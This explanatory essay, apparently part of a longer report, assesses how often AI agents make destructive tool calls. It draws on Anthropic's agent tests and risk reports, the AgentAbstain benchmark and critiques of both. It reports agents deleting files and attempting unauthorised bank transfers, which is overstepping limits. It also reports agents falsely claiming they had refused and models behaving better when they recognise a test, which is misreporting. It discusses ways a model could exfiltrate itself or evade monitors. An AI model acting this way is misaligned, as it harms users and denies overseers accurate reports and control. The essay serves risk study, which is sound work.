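The test counts two kinds of failure. A run is destructive if the agent goes beyond what it has permission to do and, for example, disrupts other users or services. A run is ineffective if the agent gives up without properly looking for a safe alternative. The test counts ineffective runs because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing to do anything. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%, a significant improvement on every earlier model that Anthropic tested.

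OpenAI connects similar pressure with the Hugging Face break-in. Its explanation of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes a section on "difficult tasks without a safe exit".

The rate in everyday work should be far below 0.3%, because Anthropic designed every scenario to tempt the agent. But the agent may have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. In one experiment, outside testers asked an early version of the model to tell real work from imitations, and it was right 78% of the time.

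Anthropic's second test used real sessions in which Mythos Preview or the older Claude Opus 4.6 had done something destructive while coding for Anthropic's staff, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. Researchers cut each session off just before that action, asked each model for the next step, and had an AI judge decide whether it was destructive. Mythos Preview chose a destructive step less often than Opus 4.6, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. Both models acted destructively in fewer than half of the replays.

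The company also checked whether the model admitted what it had done, since an agent that hides its mistakes gives no early warning. An automated auditor tested the models in many invented situations, and a judge scored each for reckless tool use and deception. The company found no cases in which the final version of Mythos Preview took a seriously destructive action without fully disclosing it.

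### Knowing when to stop

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether agents recognise when they should not act. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks with the help of AI models and ran them in simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second is identical except for one change that introduces a problem, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other, so the agent should refuse or ask a question.

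An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25%. Seventeen models averaged 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 59.5% and 59.4%.

The agents handled the first version correctly 80.6% of the time on average, but the second only 59.1% of the time. They failed the second version in different ways:

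- In 17.8% of runs, the agent didn't take the wrong action but also didn't explain that there was a problem.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 2.6%, it went ahead and then reported that it had refused.

These figures are much higher than Anthropic's 0.3%, but they measure something different. Half of the tasks in *AgentAbstain* ask only for a report, so the worst outcome is a wrong answer. Many of the others involve actions such as sending an email, which can be a mistake without destroying anything. The benchmark measures lack of restraint, and only some of the failures it counts would be destructive calls.

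Its most important result for the premise is that skill and restraint are largely separate. A model that completed the first version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second version (the correlation averaged −0.10, where zero would mean no relationship). Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points, respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. A company that promotes agents based on completed work would not notice this difference in restraint.

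The agents were also no more cautious when their actions would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved an action and 61.8% of the information-only tasks. When the reason to stop appeared partway through a task, 74% of the agents that failed had seen it in a tool's output and carried on.

In one task, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should not have made. The transfer failed only because the simulated account's balance was too small. The minimum capacity in AWS's removal tool is the same kind of protection.

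Liu and colleagues tested models available by May 2026. Newer models may do better, but that isn't guaranteed. Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview, and it took severely harmful actions in most runs of Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI exercise. That test measured a different kind of behaviour, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a low rate on one test is limited evidence of how a model, or its successor, will behave in another situation.

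### Anthropic's risk reports

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic found strong reassurance against harm that would require a long, reliable and well-hidden effort by Opus 4, but "less reassurance" about harm from one-off actions. The main weakness of the competence argument is that unreliability, which will probably ruin a plan with 50 steps, does nothing to prevent a single bad call and may make one more likely. Anthropic still judged the overall risk to be very low, though not negligible, partly because it found no consistent dangerous goals in the model.

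It has become less safe to assume that an AI agent would fail at a long task. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, but in April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts on aims or reasoning its developer would reject.

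The report distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones. For most reversible threats inside the company, it argues that a model inclined to do harm would probably try more than once, and that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt, and staff could then limit the damage. This argument depends on an earlier claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to reliably get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence.

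Anthropic concentrates on two irreversible threats. A model could copy itself out of the company and keep running elsewhere, or it could keep running inside the company without supervision. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect either in time. Both would take sustained activity, unlike a single mistaken command to a shared system.

Anthropic also distinguishes misalignment that appears across many situations from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and it is less confident about the second kind because testing can miss it. This distinction matters for the fifth premise, which assumes that an agent's faults will appear in small jobs. Carelessness could depend on context in the same way. An agent may be careful with test databases for a year, then act recklessly the first time a live service is failing and somebody tells it to hurry.

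METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could not check Anthropic's evidence themselves.

#### Why repeated attempts don't help with one irreversible call

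Suppose a monitor catches each harmful attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it misses all of k attempts is

(1 − q)^k

If q is 30%, the monitor misses a single attempt 70% of the time but misses ten in a row only about 3% of the time, so even a fairly poor monitor will expose a model that keeps trying. If the damage is reversible, staff can then repair what the earlier attempts did.

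If the first attempt does irreversible damage, catching the fifth is too late. An agent that makes an honest mistake may also never make a second attempt, because it isn't trying to cause harm. The first argument helps least here, since it relies on repeated attempts and reversible damage. Anthropic is right not to apply it to irreversible threats.

A control that acts before the command runs can help. Besides monitoring that reviews activity afterwards, Anthropic lists several "blocking interventions", including sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers (programs that recognise and stop dangerous actions). A blocking control has only one chance to stop each call, so if it works 99% of the time, one destructive call in 100 gets through.

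These controls mainly protect Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic makes a more cautious claim about outside customers, such as a cloud provider or utility that uses the model. It thinks their use is less likely than its own to cause catastrophic harm, but that any such harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated."

### Whether to count honest mistakes

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threat model covers deliberate damage by an AI but explicitly leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks the events at OpenAI show why this is too narrow. Breaking into Hugging Face was arguably intentional, but much of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. Mowshowitz also cites AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that an agent with good aims could be careless when it starts other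 agents or trains a new model, and so create a dangerous system that nobody intended.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's scope. It defines a model's reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published intentions for the model. A mistake caused by missing information doesn't meet that definition and calls for different safeguards. A model pursuing a harmful goal can look for the weakest point and wait until nobody is watching, and it may behave well in tests. Honest mistakes aren't aimed at anything, so testing can measure how often they happen, and backups, narrow permissions and staged releases all reduce the damage.

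Mowshowitz accepts that honest mistakes are not misalignment, but disagrees with Anthropic over whether an assessment of catastrophic risk can leave them out. Leaving them out is defensible in a report about misalignment, but it means Anthropic's "low" rating can't be used as an estimate of the risk from accidents.

Honest mistakes are also hard to distinguish from misalignment in practice. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system, even though its instructions warned against destructive commands. That might be an honest mistake or recklessness, which Anthropic now treats as misalignment in its account of the PyPI incident.

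Mowshowitz doubts the argument about repeated attempts as well. Anthropic's agents attacked real outside systems in three tests, and the company found out only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old records. Developers also already tolerate some bad behaviour. If early signs of a serious problem look like the minor faults staff see every week, people may detect them and still not act.

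### An estimate with invented inputs

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how often an agent will issue a destructive call that spreads. An example with invented numbers can still show which of them matter. Suppose that

- agents around the world make a billion tool calls a day;
- one call in ten million is a destructive mistake;
- one in 100,000 of those mistakes affects a control that can spread the damage, such as DynamoDB's address record.

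Multiplying the first two numbers gives 100 destructive mistakes a day. Multiplying that by the third gives 0.001 spreading events a day, or one about every 1,000 days. The table shows how the result changes if any one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of ten. The effect is the same for each input because they are multiplied together. The last column assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate.

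| Change to the invented inputs | Average time between events | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 days | 31% |
| One input ten times higher | 100 days | 97% |
| One input ten times lower | 10,000 days (27 years) | 4% |
| All three ten times higher | 1 day | Almost certain |
| All three ten times lower | 1 million days (2,700 years) | 0.04% |

The results differ by a factor of a million, which is too wide a range to predict whether such an event will happen soon. Still, the estimate shows that a tiny error rate is not enough for safety when agents make so many calls.

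The record so far rules out some of the higher estimates, since people would know if events happened every day. If they happened once every 100 days on average, the chance of a year without one would be less than 3%. At once every 1,000 days, the chance would be 69%, so a year without one is little evidence against the original estimate. This reasoning assumes that agents made a billion calls a day throughout the year and that companies would have disclosed the cause of an outage.

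Test results can't directly replace the second input, because Anthropic's 0.3% is a share of tempting scenarios, not of calls. It would match a rate of one in ten million calls only if an agent met such a scenario about once in every 30,000 calls, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

The third input is probably the least stable, because it depends on what companies let agents control. There is little public evidence of agents operating industrial equipment without a person's approval, but that could change within a few years. A model's error rate, by contrast, may change only when a new version comes out. The inputs also affect each other. Suppose a better model makes a tenth as many destructive mistakes, and companies then trust it with so many important systems that the share of mistakes affecting those systems rises a hundredfold. Spreading events would become ten times as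 frequent. Companies could prevent this by adding stronger limits to those systems before giving agents access.

Most of these events would not be catastrophes. Many would end within a day, as the cloud outages did. If one in 100 (another invented figure) caused a billion dollars of damage, the original estimate would imply about one such event every 270 years. If one in ten did, it would imply about one every 27 years.

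### Copies of one model

The table assumes that agents make mistakes independently. But thousands of companies may use the same model, and its copies have the same weaknesses.

Suppose 1,000 companies each use a copy of the same AI agent to maintain their servers, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of making a destructive mistake on any day. On average, there is one mistake a day. If the mistakes are independent, ten or more would happen on the same day only about once in nine million days. Now suppose instead that all the copies fail together when they read a confusing instruction in a software vendor's manual, and that this happens on one day in 1,000. The average is still one mistake a day, but all 1,000 companies need help on the same day.

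This would be a form of fan-out, with the model as the shared dependency. Each company's agent would send its own tool call, so no single call would cause all the damage. Separate credentials would not contain the damage, since each agent would already be using its own company's credentials. It would help if the agents did this work on different days, because the first few failures could serve as a warning to the other companies.

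The available evidence suggests that copies of a model often share errors, though not always. In Kaya and colleagues' database experiment, repeated runs of the same model on the same task nearly always ended the same way. But in Anthropic's replays of real coding sessions, the models usually did something else at the point where one of them had gone wrong. The mistakes may still be far from independent, since even a 20% chance of repeating another copy's error would be much higher than a copy's ordinary error rate.

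Using a different company's model offers only limited protection. Liu and colleagues found 16 pairs of tasks in which nearly every model could do the job but at most one recognised when it shouldn't. All 17 models succeeded on 36% of the tasks where they should act, but only 9% of those where they should hold back.

Shared errors also make it less effective to have one agent check another. Suppose an agent proposes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 tasks. A reviewer that independently misses one bad proposal in 100 lets a mistake through once in 100,000 tasks. If the reviewer is a copy that shares the first agent's error 40% of the time, mistakes get through about once in 2,500 tasks. A person or a fixed limit in the software is less likely than a copy to miss the same mistakes.

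When many agents are copies of one model, a failure in any of them is early evidence about all of them. If an agent deletes one company's database, the developer can study the mistake and correct the model for everyone, whereas human operators each have to learn the lesson separately. But the developer has to hear about the failure first, and many companies have reasons to keep failures quiet.

### AI-driven patching and the outages of November 2026

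AI could also increase the number of spreading failures without any agent issuing a destructive command. As models find more software flaws, companies have to release more fixes, known as patches, and every patch has some chance of breaking a working system.

Several large failures occurred within a few days in November 2026. Besides Microsoft's email outage and the FAA's flight stoppage, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and some applications used by United Airlines pilots went down for 30 minutes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that officials had ruled out cyberattacks. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Clayton attributed the failures to companies patching flaws on a "much larger scale" than before. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change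 code could be contributing.

Clayton's explanation is plausible in general. If each of Microsoft's security fixes had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage (an invented figure), the company could expect one about every five years at its earlier rate of 170 fixes a month, and one about every seven months at the recent rate of 1,400. The chance per fix may also rise when people hurry. Prince Kohli, a software executive quoted by Deutscher, thinks companies often release fixes without fully understanding how they will affect connected systems.

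This explanation fits the two best-documented failures less well. The FAA's trouble began with new equipment, not a patch. Microsoft's outage involved a faulty fix, but the company had released it gradually, months earlier. Haste may have affected Microsoft's testing, but nothing published shows that AI had found the original problem or that pressure from AI had shortened the testing.

Specialists disagree about whether the outages were unusual. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million American reports in seven days, the most in any week for a year. But the site counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would have been typical. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the failures had very little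 in common. Fong-Jones regards them as a kind of cascade that engineers have known about for decades, and as unrelated to the use of AI to write code.

David Woods, who studies failures in complex systems at Ohio State University, puts more blame on companies that cut tests and cross-checks to work faster and more cheaply. If Woods is right, each change becomes more likely to cause a failure while AI increases the number of changes companies make. People would still approve most of those changes, and ordinary update systems would distribute them, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.
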